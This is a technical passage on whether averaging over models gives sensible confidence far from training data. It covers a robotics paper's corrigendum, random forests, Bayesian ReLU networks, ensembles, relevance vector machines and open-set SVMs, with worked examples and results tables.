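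The original results seemed to favour averaging. The Gaussian processes and the forest made more of their mistakes at probabilities near 0.5, where a cautious robot stops anyway, while the SVMs' total cost rose steeply with C. Grimmett and colleagues concluded that classifiers that average make better decisions and "thus will cause fewer catastrophic accidents".

### The missing probabilities

The authors' copy of the paper ends with a corrigendum that withdraws most of this conclusion. The researchers found that their SVMs never returned probabilities in a range from below 0.000001 up to 0.0025. The cause was a limit they had set on the optimisation that calibrates the SVM's scores. Some outputs that belonged in this range fell below it, so a mistake could look far more confident than it should have.

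Under the decision rule, the probability threshold is 0.0025 for C = 399 and 0.000001 for a C of about a million. Between these two values of C, the threshold fell inside the gap, so raising C didn't make a robot with an SVM any more cautious. It kept driving past the same patches while the penalty for each miss grew. For example, suppose the SVM should have given a traffic light a probability of 0.001. With that output, the robot would have stopped at C = 10,000. With the output pushed below 0.000001, it would have driven on and incurred a penalty of 10,000.

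The researchers changed the limit and repeated the experiment on the three datasets with more runs. Both SVMs made better high-confidence decisions than before, and the one with the squared-exponential kernel improved most.

- On traffic lights, the linear SVM improved but still cost more than every other classifier except LogitBoost.
- On pedestrians, both SVMs still made bad decisions, though less catastrophic ones than in the original paper.
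- On cars, the linear SVM did as badly as before, and the additional runs revealed catastrophic decisions by the linear Gaussian process as well.

In the corrigendum, Grimmett and colleagues still find that the classifiers that average look more introspective, because they are more uncertain when they make mistakes on all three datasets. But they now say that the differences "do not seem to make a tangible difference in decision making", and that no real classifier consistently avoided catastrophic outcomes on all three. They say the forest did avoid serious errors, but only by being uncertain about all its decisions.

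The calibration error had no important effect on the road-sign results. It affected only the most confident outputs, whose entropy was already low. A probability of 0.0025, for example, has an entropy of only 0.025.

The correction removes the main evidence for the fifth premise but doesn't show the premise is false. When C is a million, one miss accounts for almost all of a run's total penalty, so the comparison depends on a few patches. The linear Gaussian process looked safe on cars until the researchers added more runs. An experiment this noisy could easily fail to detect a moderate advantage.

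The correction is also easy to overlook because the abstract in the Technical University of Munich's publication record still says that better introspection leads to improved decision making.

### Two idealised classifiers

To judge how introspective the real classifiers were, the researchers compared them with two invented ones. Both mislabel a quarter of their inputs when the two classes are equally common. The "uniform" classifier has a 25% chance of being wrong whatever probability it gives, so its confidence doesn't help predict its mistakes. The "optimal" classifier makes all its mistakes at probabilities around 0.5 and is always right when its uncertainty is below a certain level. The researchers simulated the outputs of both for 2,000 objects and 5,000 backgrounds, the same numbers as in the car test.

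As expected, the optimal classifier's total cost was never higher than the uniform classifier's at any value of C. As C grows, the optimal classifier's total cost approaches 5,000, the cost of stopping for every background. This shows that introspection can improve decisions even when accuracy stays the same, although nobody has built the optimal classifier.

A rough calculation suggests how large the benefit is. Assume the uniform classifier spreads its outputs evenly from 0 to 1 when the classes are balanced. For any threshold t up to 0.5, a share t/2 of the objects then gets a probability below t. With 2,000 objects and a threshold of 1/(1 + C), the robot misses 1,000/(1 + C) of them on average. Each miss adds C to the total, so misses add about 1,000 altogether, however large C is. The expected total is therefore about 6,000, only a fifth more than the optimal classifier's.

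Individual runs vary a lot around the average. At C = 10,000, the robot misses an object in roughly one run out of ten and incurs a cost of 10,000. Still, even a classifier with no introspection keeps costs under control on average, provided that few of its outputs are extreme. Costs grow out of control when mistakes cluster near zero. This happened with the real classifiers that had a single boundary, which were overconfident even compared with the uniform classifier. Most of the real classifiers fell between the optimal classifier and the uniform one. The Gaussian processes came closest to the optimal classifier, while the linear SVM and LogitBoost were more like the uniform one.

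When some mistakes are much worse than others, avoiding unjustified extreme probabilities may matter more than ranking mistakes correctly. Averaging is one way to avoid them. Capping a single model's confidence is another, although it would make the robot stop more often.

### Choosing which images to label

Uncertainty is useful for choosing which examples people should label in active learning, as well as for deciding when to stop a car. *Driven Learning for Driving* (Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues, 2013) compared an IVM with a squared-exponential SVM on this labelling task, using the Paris traffic lights.

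In their main experiment, the researchers trained an IVM and an SVM on the same 200 traffic lights and 200 background patches, then ran both on 1,000 new patches. For each classifier, they added up to 50 of the patches it was least certain about to its training set, with the correct labels. They then trained a new IVM and a new SVM on each of the two enlarged sets. Over 100 repetitions, both kinds of classifier had better precision and recall when trained on the set with the IVM's patches than on the set with the SVM's.

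In a longer test, each classifier started with 50 traffic lights and 500 backgrounds and issued new label queries after every batch of 1,000 patches. The IVM's F1 score was lower than the SVM's at first, but it was higher by the third round of training and stayed higher.

The calibration error in the 2016 paper would not affect a result like this. A patch qualified for labelling only if its normalised entropy was above 0.97, which means a probability between about 0.4 and 0.6. Active learning depends on good estimates in the middle of the range, where the evidence for averaging is better than at the extreme end used in the driving experiment.

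An overconfident classifier has fewer outputs in this narrow range, so the SVM may have selected fewer than 50 patches. Part of the IVM's advantage could then come from having more patches labelled rather than from selecting more informative ones.

### Other differences between the classifiers

The Gaussian processes differed from the SVMs in more than averaging. The researchers chose the SVMs' kernel settings by cross-validation and the Gaussian processes' by the evidence, so an SVM and a Gaussian process with the same type of kernel could have had very different length scales. A fairer test of averaging would compare a single trained Gaussian process's averaged probabilities with those computed from its mean score alone.

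The IVM discards more than half of the training examples, so it should at best match the full Gaussian process, but it often did better. Grimmett and colleagues suspect that its software library found better kernel settings. If the choice of library can outweigh the loss of 60% of the data, it could also account for some of the gap between the Gaussian processes and the SVMs.

The original paper nevertheless treats introspection as a property of types of classifier rather than of individual ones, although it notes that different kernels can produce very different behaviour. The corrigendum is more cautious and lists the choice of kernel and the way the probabilities are calibrated as factors that the experiment did not control.

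It is also unclear how far the results carry over to larger systems. More training data leaves fewer models plausible, so the advantage of averaging should shrink near the data. The IVMs did become more confident in both their right and wrong answers as they used more of the training set. The features were also designed by hand, whereas a neural network learns its own and can place an unseen class somewhere quite different. The researchers left deep networks to future work.

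They also raised the possibility of training a classifier to be introspective. Mund, Triebel and Cremers tried this with boosting in *Active Online Confidence Boosting for Efficient Object Classification*. Their method gives more weight to training examples that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. They report that this reduces overconfidence, though the boosted classifier still has a single decision boundary.

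### Tests by other researchers

Grimmett and colleagues cite one study as confirmation that Gaussian processes are more introspective than SVMs. *Learning to assess terrain from human demonstration using an introspective Gaussian-process classifier* (Berczi, Posner and Barfoot, 2015) describes a robot that learns which ground it can cross. Ingmar Posner co-wrote both papers, so the study isn't an independent replication.

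Blair, Thompson and Robertson (2014), a group in Edinburgh, ran a more independent test and got a different result. In *Introspective Classification for Pedestrian Detection*, they compared boosted trees, SVMs and Gaussian processes on a standard set of pedestrian images. They averaged the squared difference between each predicted probability and the truth over the detections, then doubled it, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. A detector that always answered 0.5 would score 0.5.

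| Detector | Source of the probability | Error | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | Fixed sigmoid | 0.797 | 326 |
| AdaBoost | Platt's method | 0.331 | 93 |
| LogitBoost | Fixed sigmoid | 0.813 | 341 |
| Linear SVM | Fixed sigmoid | 0.691 | 548 |
| Gaussian process, squared-exponential | Averaging | 0.595 | 1,030 |
| Gaussian process, linear | Averaging | 0.978 | 4,792 |
| AdaBoost, then Gaussian process | Averaging | 0.410 | 118 |

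With a fixed sigmoid, the boosted classifiers did worse than the squared-exponential Gaussian process, as the argument from robotics predicts. AdaBoost did much better than the Gaussian process when calibrated with Platt's method, although it still had only one boundary. This supports the suspicion that LogitBoost did badly on the road signs mainly because it was uncalibrated.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the Gaussian process, because it produced over a thousand false detections and the error measure penalises poor accuracy as well as unsuitable confidence. The last row partly corrects for this by using AdaBoost to find the candidates and the Gaussian process only to give them new probabilities. The error of this combination was still higher than that of AdaBoost with Platt's method. The Gaussian process was also far slower, at 142 seconds compared with 0.06 for AdaBoost, although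 the two programs were written in different programming languages.

These images contained the same kind of object as the training data, so the experiment tested ordinary mistakes. Calibration should help with those, but the held-out examples it uses include none from an unseen class.

In *Identifying Anomalous Objects in SAS Imagery Using Uncertainty*, the same three researchers, Blair, Thompson and Robertson, later tested an unseen class in sonar images of the seabed. The known objects were cones and wedges, and the unseen ones were cylinders. The researchers trained SVMs with Platt's method on the known shapes and flagged any region where the normalised entropy was above 0.9 and no known object had been detected.

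The squared-exponential SVMs flagged 12 of the 27 cylinders in one test set, with 17 false alarms. The linear SVMs flagged 24, but with 2,804 false alarms, too many to be useful to an operator. So classifiers with a single boundary can sometimes detect a class they have never seen, and the kernel greatly affected how well they did it. A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel might have done better, but the researchers could not get one to separate the training classes.

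## When averaging over models still gives confident answers

The fourth premise of the argument from robotics is that averaging predicted probabilities over the plausible models restores the uncertainty that a single model leaves out. This works for an input far from the training data only if the plausible models disagree about that input, and in several widely used methods the models hardly disagree.

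### Random forests

In the one-feature example, each tree of a random forest needs only one split to separate the classes. Common software puts the split midway between the largest A and the smallest B in the tree's random sample. The splits differ slightly from tree to tree, but with a reasonable number of examples they all lie between 1 and 2. At x = 100, every tree votes for B, so the forest's average probability for B is 1, with no spread across trees. Averaging therefore gives a more confident answer here than the boosted model of 1,000 trees, which gave 0.9975 for the same input.

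*Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling* (Dey, LeVine and colleagues, 2022) explains the general case. Overlaying the trees of a forest divides the feature space into smaller pieces than the leaves of any one tree, but the outermost pieces still extend to infinity, and the prediction is constant within each, as in boosted trees.

To measure the effect, they made five artificial problems with two features and 10,000 training points, all inside a square from −1 to 1. They trained forests of 500 trees and small neural networks, then tested them on the area around the square, out to 5 in each direction. In that area, the average confidence of both stayed close to 1. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for telling points outside the square from points inside it.

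| Problem | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian XOR | 80 | 14 |
| Spiral | 55 | 33 |
| Circle | 29 | 2 |
| Sine wave | 86 | 29 |
| Polynomial | 82 | 8 |

On the circle problem, the forest tended to be more confident outside the data than inside it. It did fairly well on three other problems, so its trees must have disagreed about part of the area outside the data.

A second feature makes such disagreement possible. Suppose the A examples cluster around (0, 0) and the B examples around (3, 3). A tree can separate them by splitting on either feature, and about half the trees will use each. At (100, 100), all the trees vote for B. At (100, −100), the trees that split on the first feature vote for B and the others vote for A, so the forest gives a probability of 0.5 with the largest possible spread. The two inputs are equally far from the origin, and moving farther out in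 either direction doesn't change the votes. The road-sign images had 200 features, so an unseen sign probably combined their values in new ways. This may be why the forest was among the more uncertain classifiers in that experiment.

Dey and colleagues also showed people scatter plots of two of these problems and asked how confident they were about the class of a new point. Far from the plotted points, the 126 participants kept in the analysis gave an average answer of about 0.5, while the confidence of forests and networks increased. The repair Dey and colleagues proposed fits a bell-shaped density in each region, which makes the forest's output depend on distance.

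### A linear model with an uncertain slope

The moderated linear SVM stayed at a probability of 0.96 far from its data, even though its plausible scores spread apart with distance. A similar linear model shows where such a limit comes from. Take the score f(x) = w(x − 1.5), and let the posterior for the slope w be Gaussian with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At distance d to the right of the boundary, the score has mean d and variance 0.25d². MacKay's formula then gives

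p(B) ≈ sigmoid( d / √(1 + 0.25πd²/8) )

As d grows, the 1 under the root becomes negligible and d cancels. The probability approaches sigmoid(3.19), or about 0.961, and never exceeds it.

| Input x | Distance d | Single model, w = 1 | Average, MacKay's formula | Average, exact | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.08 |
| 21.5 | 20 | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.975 | 0.14 |
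| 100 | 98.5 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.977 | 0.15 |

Averaging caps the confidence but does not bring it back to 0.5. Far from the boundary, nearly every plausible model gives B a probability close to 0 or 1, so the average approaches the share of models that predict B. These are the models with a positive slope. If the slope follows a Gaussian whose mean is two standard deviations above zero, they make up 97.7% of the models.

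The other 2.3% have a negative slope and label x = 100 as A. They mislabel every training example, and the posterior includes them only because a Gaussian has tails on both sides. If the posterior contained only positive slopes, the average would tend to 1, as the single model's prediction does.

More data also raises the cap. Roughly four times as many examples would halve the standard deviation of the slope, and MacKay's formula would then level off at 0.998, although none of the extra examples would lie near x = 100. Li and colleagues found the same effect in a neural network, whose averaged predictions became less useful for OOD detection as the training set grew.

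From x = 3, on the edge of the training data, to x = 100, the mutual information rises from 0.06 to 0.15, while the entropy of the averaged prediction falls from 0.73 to 0.16. So the models disagree more with distance, as the first premise requires, but the averaged probability looks more certain. The ensembles of boosted trees showed a similar gap between the two measures.

### Why ReLU networks become certain

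Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses the fact that such a network divides the feature space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within region l, the class scores are linear functions of the input, f(x) = Vˡx + aˡ, with one row of Vˡ for each class. Because there are finitely many regions, a straight line away from the origin eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the lead of the class whose score rises fastest keeps growing.

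Their theorem concerns the softmax, which extends the sigmoid to several classes. It gives class k the probability exp(f_k) divided by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. Suppose that no Vˡ contains two identical rows. Then for almost any input x, there is a class k whose probability at the input αx tends to 1 as α tends to infinity.

Two identical rows would mean that the scores of two classes rise at the same rate. Hein and colleagues find this hard to imagine in a normally trained network. They also point out that high confidence far from the training data can't be prevented by dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to calibrate networks, or by rejecting inputs with low confidence. The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, however, because pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't be scaled up without limit.

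They prove the opposite for a single model built from squared-exponential kernels. Let the score of class k be a sum of terms α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training example x_l. If r is the distance from x to the nearest training example, all K class probabilities lie within ε of 1/K whenever

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln( A / ln(1 + Kε) )

Here A is the sum, over the training examples, of the absolute difference between two classes' weights, for the pair of classes that makes this sum largest. With two classes, A = 4 and a length scale of 1 (γ = 1/2), the model gives both classes probabilities between 0.49 and 0.51 once the nearest example is about 3.3 units away, without averaging over anything.

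### Averaging over a network's last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, asked what changes when the weights of a ReLU network have a Gaussian distribution. Their theorems cover two classes and rely on MacKay's approximation. In the cheapest version, only the last layer is uncertain. Let φ(x) be the output of the fixed layers before it, and let the score be wᵀφ(x), where w has mean μ and covariance Σ. Then for any input x,

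limit of the confidence at δx, as δ → ∞, ≤ sigmoid( ‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8) )

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the variance of the weights in the direction where they vary least. They prove a similar bound for a Gaussian over the weights of all layers. If the fixed layers have no bias terms, the confidence also stays at or below its limit from some finite distance onwards.

For a single weight with mean 1 and variance 0.25, the bound is 0.961, the same as the cap in the linear example. For 100 independent weights with that mean and variance, ‖μ‖ is 10 and the bound is only about 10⁻¹⁴ below 1. So the theorem rules out complete certainty in the limit, but it allows confidence so close to 1 that the difference has no practical effect.

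The proof doesn't require the Gaussian to be a posterior, so any wide enough distribution will lower the cap. With Laplace's approximation, confidence falls as the prior variance of the weights rises, and returns to the single network's confidence as that variance goes to zero. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore had to choose a prior variance. They considered held-out familiar data inadequate for this because it lies close to the training data, so they chose the value that balanced accurate predictions on familiar images against high entropy on images of random noise. Some of the uncertainty they measured on distant inputs came from this tuning.

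The distant test inputs were noise images with every pixel value multiplied by 100 for the two-class problems and by 2,000 for the others. The table gives the average confidence in per cent.

| Training data | Classes | Single network | Last-layer average | All classes equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two digits | 2 | 100.0 | 67.5 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 2 | 98.9 | 50.6 | 50 |
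| MNIST | 10 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 98.7 | 17.4 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 99.5 | 5.9 | 1 |

Averaging worked well in four of the five cases but made little difference on the full MNIST data. There, the averaged network was more confident about the noise than about ordinary digits, for which its confidence was 98.4%, and its AUROC was 9.6%. This seems to conflict with the paper's statement that all the Bayesian methods perform well at such distances. However, an approximation over all layers, which requires more computation, lowered the confidence on the MNIST noise to 55.6%.

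### Variance that grows fast enough

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, explains the cap. In the outermost regions of a ReLU network, as in the linear example, the mean score and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance. Their ratio can fall to zero only if the variance grows faster than the square of the distance.

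Their remedy adds a Gaussian process with a mean of zero to the network's scores. This is equivalent to adding infinitely many ReLUs, spaced evenly outwards from the data, so that more of them become active as an input moves away. With one feature, the added variance at distance d from the centre of the data is σ²d³/3, where σ² is a setting. The researchers prove that with this addition, a ReLU network with C classes and Gaussian weights gives every class a probability that tends to 1/C at αx as α tends to infinity, for any non-zero input x. The proof treats the scores as linear in the weights and uses a multi-class version of MacKay's formula. It also assumes that the training data are centred and scaled to lie close to the origin, where the added variance is negligible.

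The return to equal probabilities can be slow. Its speed depends on σ², so someone has to decide how quickly confidence should fade. In the linear example, σ² = 0.01 barely affects an input at distance 2, which still gets 0.844. But the probability of B is still 0.89 at x = 100 and only falls to 0.57 at a distance of 10,000. With σ² = 1, the probability of B at x = 100 is already down to 0.57, but the input at distance 2 drops to 0.78.

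On real images, Kristiadi and colleagues also applied the same process to the network's hidden layers. They measured each OOD detector's false positive rate (lower is better) at a true positive rate of 95%, averaged over five OOD datasets.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 28.2 | 38.9 | 17.8 | 72.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 23.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 | 74.7 |
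| Last-layer average | 24.8 | 29.8 | 15.7 | 69.5 |
| Last-layer average with added process | 3.9 | 29.6 | 13.8 | 65.8 |

The last row comes from a version tuned only on familiar data. Adding noise images to the tuning data improved detection further but made calibration on familiar images slightly worse. The deep ensemble did worse than a single network on both CIFAR datasets, so averaging over separately trained networks can hurt performance on this task.

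### Boundaries that enclose the data

One extra ReLU is enough to show what these methods add. Let the score in the one-feature example be

f(x) = 2x − 3 + v max(0, x − 3)

Every training example has x ≤ 3, so the last term is zero for all of them and every value of v fits the data equally well. Training that penalises large weights sets v to zero. But if v is below about −2.03, the score falls beyond x = 3 and is negative by x = 100. The class B region then has an upper boundary, like the limit u in the earlier example.

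If v has a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 4, about 31% of the plausible functions are negative at x = 100, and the averaged probability of B is 0.69. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the averaged probability is above 0.9999. Both priors fit the training data equally well.

Guénais and colleagues concluded that averaging over last layers expresses uncertainty on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs only if the posterior includes boundaries that enclose the training data. Ordinary training doesn't encourage a network to learn features that allow such boundaries, because those features don't help it separate the training classes. In one experiment, they trained a second classifier to recognise OOD points from a network's features. It failed with an ordinary network but succeeded when the network had also learned to recognise OOD points during training. They attribute the failure to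 the training objective, since the same architecture can produce suitable features.

The BaCOUn method generates artificial points around the edge of the training data and trains a network to assign them to an extra class. It then keeps the network's features and fits a Bayesian last layer to the original classes. When trained on two grades of wine, it gave higher knowledge uncertainty for wines of other grades than for those two, and higher still for artificial out-of-distribution points.

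In the paper's two-feature example, the single network trained with the extra class already labels distant points as out-of-distribution (OOD), so the averaging isn't what locates the edge of the data. The Bayesian last layer expresses the uncertainty at those points as disagreement between plausible models and separates it from the uncertainty caused by overlapping classes.

### A Bayesian model that is most certain where it has no data

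The relevance vector machine averages over a posterior, but the functions plausible under that posterior differ less the farther an input lies from the data. *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine* (Tipping, 2001) introduced it as a Bayesian model with the same functional form as an SVM. Each weight in its sum of kernels has a Gaussian prior with its own variance. Training adjusts these variances to maximise the evidence, which drives many of them to zero and removes the corresponding kernels. The training examples whose kernels remain are the relevance vectors.

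Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005), in *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, analysed its predictions in regression. The variance of a prediction is

v(x) = σ² + φ(x) Σ φ(x)ᵀ

where σ² is now the noise variance, φ(x) lists the kernel values at x, and Σ is the posterior covariance of the weights. With squared-exponential kernels, all the values in φ(x) vanish far from the relevance vectors. Only the noise remains, and the model has no uncertainty at all about the underlying function.

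The cause is the prior, which lets the functions vary only near the kernels. Suppose two kernels of length scale 1 are centered at 0.5 and 2.5, and their weights have a prior variance of 9. Before training, the score has a variance of 9.2 at x = 2.5, 0.16 at x = 4.5 and practically zero at x = 100. The earlier Gaussian process had the same length scale and prior variance, but even after training, its score had a variance of 8.9 at x = 4.5 and 9 at x = 100.

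The fault is harder to notice in classification. A score that fades to zero gives a probability of 0.5, as Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela acknowledge, even though the plausible functions all agree. If the model also had a known constant term of 1, every plausible function would approach 1 far from the data. The averaged probability there would be 0.73, and no disagreement between the functions would show that this value did not come from the training data.

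Their repair adds a temporary kernel centred on each new input, with a prior variance equal to the variance of the training targets. They tested it on Boston house prices, where the original machine kept an average of 27 relevance vectors from about 455 training examples. The average negative log density of the true prices (lower is better) fell from 0.469 to 0.408, but a full Gaussian process reached 0.219. The repaired machine also needs the whole training set for every prediction, so it is no longer sparse, and they don't recommend it for practical use.

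Adding kernels at every point of the feature space, instead of one per query, turns the relevance vector machine into a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel. Both models average over a posterior, but at x = 100 the Gaussian process has its greatest uncertainty about the function and the relevance vector machine has none, because their priors allow different functions there. Whether averaging helps with a distant input therefore depends on the prior, kernel or model family.

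### Ensembles whose members agree

People who train deep ensembles rarely write down a prior, and rely on randomness in training to make the members differ. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. Only a test can establish whether the members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

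A theorem in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* shows how the starting weights can take the place of a prior. Consider a linear model with two features in which the second feature is zero for every training example. Training fixes the first weight and leaves the second at its random starting value. For a query whose second feature is 3, the ensemble members' predictions have a standard deviation of 3α, where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights, so the predictions' standard deviation is 0.3 when α = 0.1 and 3 when α = 1. The paper proves the general version for linear models with more weights than training examples. The disagreement matches the Bayesian posterior only if α equals the standard deviation of the prior.

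The same paper describes the opposite case, in which disagreement vanishes. A hidden coin flip sets the probability of label B at an unseen input to either 0.9 or 0.1, and the training data carry no information about the result. The correct average is 0.5, and a posterior over the two possibilities would have a mutual information of 0.53. Ensembles of eight small networks were trained to predict the label over many random draws of the coin. Their mutual information fell from 0.33 to 0.0005 during training because every member learned to answer 0.5. The averaged probability was correct, but the spread between members no longer reflected the uncertainty about the coin.

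#### Road networks

In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) found widespread agreement among networks that pass information between neighbouring nodes of a graph. One task was to predict traffic speeds across a road network from measurements at some of its nodes. They scored each method by the average negative log-likelihood of the true speeds, where lower is better.

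| Method | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Same prediction everywhere | 1.37 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 |
| Ensemble of five graph networks | 2.39 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 |

The Gaussian process became more uncertain away from the measured points, but the ensemble's uncertainty was low everywhere and sometimes peaked at those points. On the classification datasets in the main comparison, ensembles raised the likelihood of the test labels by less than 1% over a single network, compared with about 20% on well-known image benchmarks. The gain stayed below 3% on data chosen to differ from the training data, where more disagreement among the networks would have been useful.

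The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. Vieira and colleagues link this to smoothing, since these networks tend to give neighbouring nodes similar predictions. They measure roughness by an energy, the sum of the squared differences between neighbours. If all members fit the training nodes exactly, the variance of their predictions, summed over all nodes, is at most

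(ρ − E) / λ

where ρ is an upper limit on the members' average energy, E is the lowest energy that fits the training labels, and λ is smaller when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes.

For example, take three nodes in a row, with training values of 0 and 1 at the ends and a prediction z in the middle. The energy is z² + (1 − z)², which has a minimum of 0.5 at z = 0.5, and λ is 2. If smoothing keeps the average energy to 0.6, the variance of z can't exceed 0.05, however many networks are in the ensemble. The bound depends on how smooth the trained networks are, so it doesn't explain why the Bayesian graph network did better than the ensemble on the same roads.

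#### Members that share parts

Agreement is also common when the members share most of a network to save computation. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes separately trained networks as highly diverse and members drawn from around one solution as very similar. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested BatchEnsemble, whose members share their main weights and differ only in how they rescale each layer's inputs and outputs. On MNIST, its four members hardly ever disagreed on familiar, altered or OOD images, while separately trained networks of the same design did disagree.

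Another way to reduce computation is to train several final layers on one frozen set of features. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) notes that these layers receive the same features, labels and training objective, which can make their decisions more alike. In *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), three models that predicted what would happen next in a simulated environment shared a frozen encoder. Their disagreement rose by only 13% when the environment's appearance changed, and by 24 to 28% when the preceding events were replaced with others. The models had received only about 5% of the usual training, which affects the absolute level of disagreement more than these relative increases.

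Forcing ensemble members to disagree doesn't always improve OOD detection. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) restored disagreement between final layers on every set of features it tested, but detection improved only when the features were good. If the shared features place an unfamiliar input in the middle of a familiar class, final layers that classify that class correctly will tend to agree about the input too.

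The number of members also limits mutual information, which can't exceed log M for M equally weighted members. For two classes, this limit has no effect, because two members are enough to reach the maximum of 1 on the normalised scale. For 1,000 classes, five members can reach at most 0.23. *Position* (2026) argues that limits of this kind make disagreement unreliable for OOD detection, but the high AUROCs of the boosted ensembles show that it can still rank inputs well in some problems.

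Separately trained models can also agree on the wrong answer. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) trained five models to predict the future states of an environment. When the actions resembled those in the training data, the rank correlation between the models' disagreement and their error was 0.678. With random actions it was 0.027, so disagreement was almost useless for identifying wrong predictions. The predicted states had drifted towards those in the training data and away from what actually happened. Combining disagreement with a score for how close an input was to the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone.

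## Single models that measure distance, and what one probability cannot say

The third premise of the argument from robotics is that a probability computed from one model is overconfident far from the training data. The squared-exponential SVM is a partial exception, since far from the data its score approaches a constant, which gives a probability of 0.5 when the classes are balanced. Other single-model methods deliberately make confidence fall as an input gets farther from the training examples.

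### Open-set support vector machines

Open-set recognition means assigning inputs to known classes while rejecting those that belong to none of them. One goal is to limit what a classifier accepts in open space. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) defines open space as the region outside balls of a chosen radius around the training examples. In the one-feature example with a radius of 0.5, open space is everything below −0.5 or above 3.5. A linear SVM labels everything above 3.5 as class B.

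An early remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second boundary parallel to the SVM's and assigns an input to class B only if it falls between the two. With one feature, the second boundary is the upper limit u from the earlier examples. With two features, the accepted region is a strip that still extends infinitely along the boundaries.

Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, set a stricter requirement for their compact abating probability models, in which the probability of every known class must fall as an input moves from the data towards open space. Their main example is the W-SVM, named after the Weibull distribution, which statisticians use to model extreme values. It handles each known class in three steps.

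1. A one-class SVM, which learns only from examples of the class itself, gives a probability that falls with distance from them. If this probability is below a threshold, usually 0.001, the program rules the class out.
2. An ordinary SVM separates the class from all the others. One Weibull curve turns its score into a probability that the input belongs to the class, and a reversed curve gives the probability that it does not belong to the others.
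3. The program multiplies these two probabilities. It reports the class with the largest product, or "unknown" if every product is too low.

*Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) recommends setting the cut-off for the last step to half the "openness" of the problem. Openness depends on how many classes missing from training will appear, so someone has to guess that number in advance.

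At x = 100, the one-class SVM rejects the input. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016) point out in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* that this step, not the Weibull curves, limits the accepted region. The PI-SVM, a related method without this step, can accept an unlimited region.

They also prove a simpler result, that an ordinary SVM with a squared-exponential kernel gives its positive label to a limited region if and only if its bias is negative. This is because the SVM's score approaches the bias as inputs get farther from the training data. The result matters when a program trains one SVM per class against all the rest and labels an input "unknown" if every SVM rejects it.

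Under the idealised formula for the bias, many-class problems should often satisfy the condition without special effort. With ten equally common classes, each SVM gets one positive example for every nine negative ones, so its bias is −0.8 and all ten reject a distant input. With two balanced classes, the bias is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. A trained SVM's bias can also differ from the formula. In an artificial problem that Mendes Júnior and colleagues plotted, one SVM had a positive bias and accepted all distant inputs as members of its class. Their method adds the bias to the training objective with enough weight to make it negative.

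*Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) shows that a weighted sum of abating models is also abating if no weight is negative, so applying a threshold to the sum limits the region it accepts. This result doesn't cover an ordinary SVM score, which has negative terms and a bias.

Each of these methods keeps one model and lowers its confidence with distance, so none of them represents a spread. But the W-SVM's class probabilities, unlike Platt's, need not add up to 1. At x = 100, it gives both A and B a probability of practically zero. The program can therefore treat a distant input, which would fail the one-class test, differently from an input in a region where the classes overlap, which would pass it.

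### Gaussian kernels in place of flat regions

Dey and colleagues repair random forests and ReLU networks by replacing the constant or linear function in each region with a Gaussian density, which falls toward zero with distance in every direction.

For a forest, overlaying all the trees divides the input space into small regions. In each region, the method fits a Gaussian to each class by estimating a mean and a covariance. Most regions hold few examples, so the estimates also use examples from other regions, each weighted by the share of trees that put it in the same leaf as the region. For a network, a region contains the inputs that activate the same ReLUs, and an outside example gets less weight the more the network's response to it differs from the region's linear function. Adding up the Gaussians for each class k across regions gives its density f_k(x).

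The densities alone would not give a probability of 0.5 far away. At x = 100 both are practically zero, but B's is still vastly larger than A's, and Bayes' rule uses only their ratio. Dey and colleagues therefore add the same small constant to both:

δ = (lowest density at any training example) / (C × N)

Here N is the number of training examples and C is a constant the designer chooses. Near the data, δ makes almost no difference, but far away it outweighs both densities, so the probability of each class returns to that class's share of the training set.

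In the one-feature example, one Gaussian per class with a standard deviation of 0.29 and C = 1 gives these probabilities.

| Input x | p(B) with 100 training examples | p(B) with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

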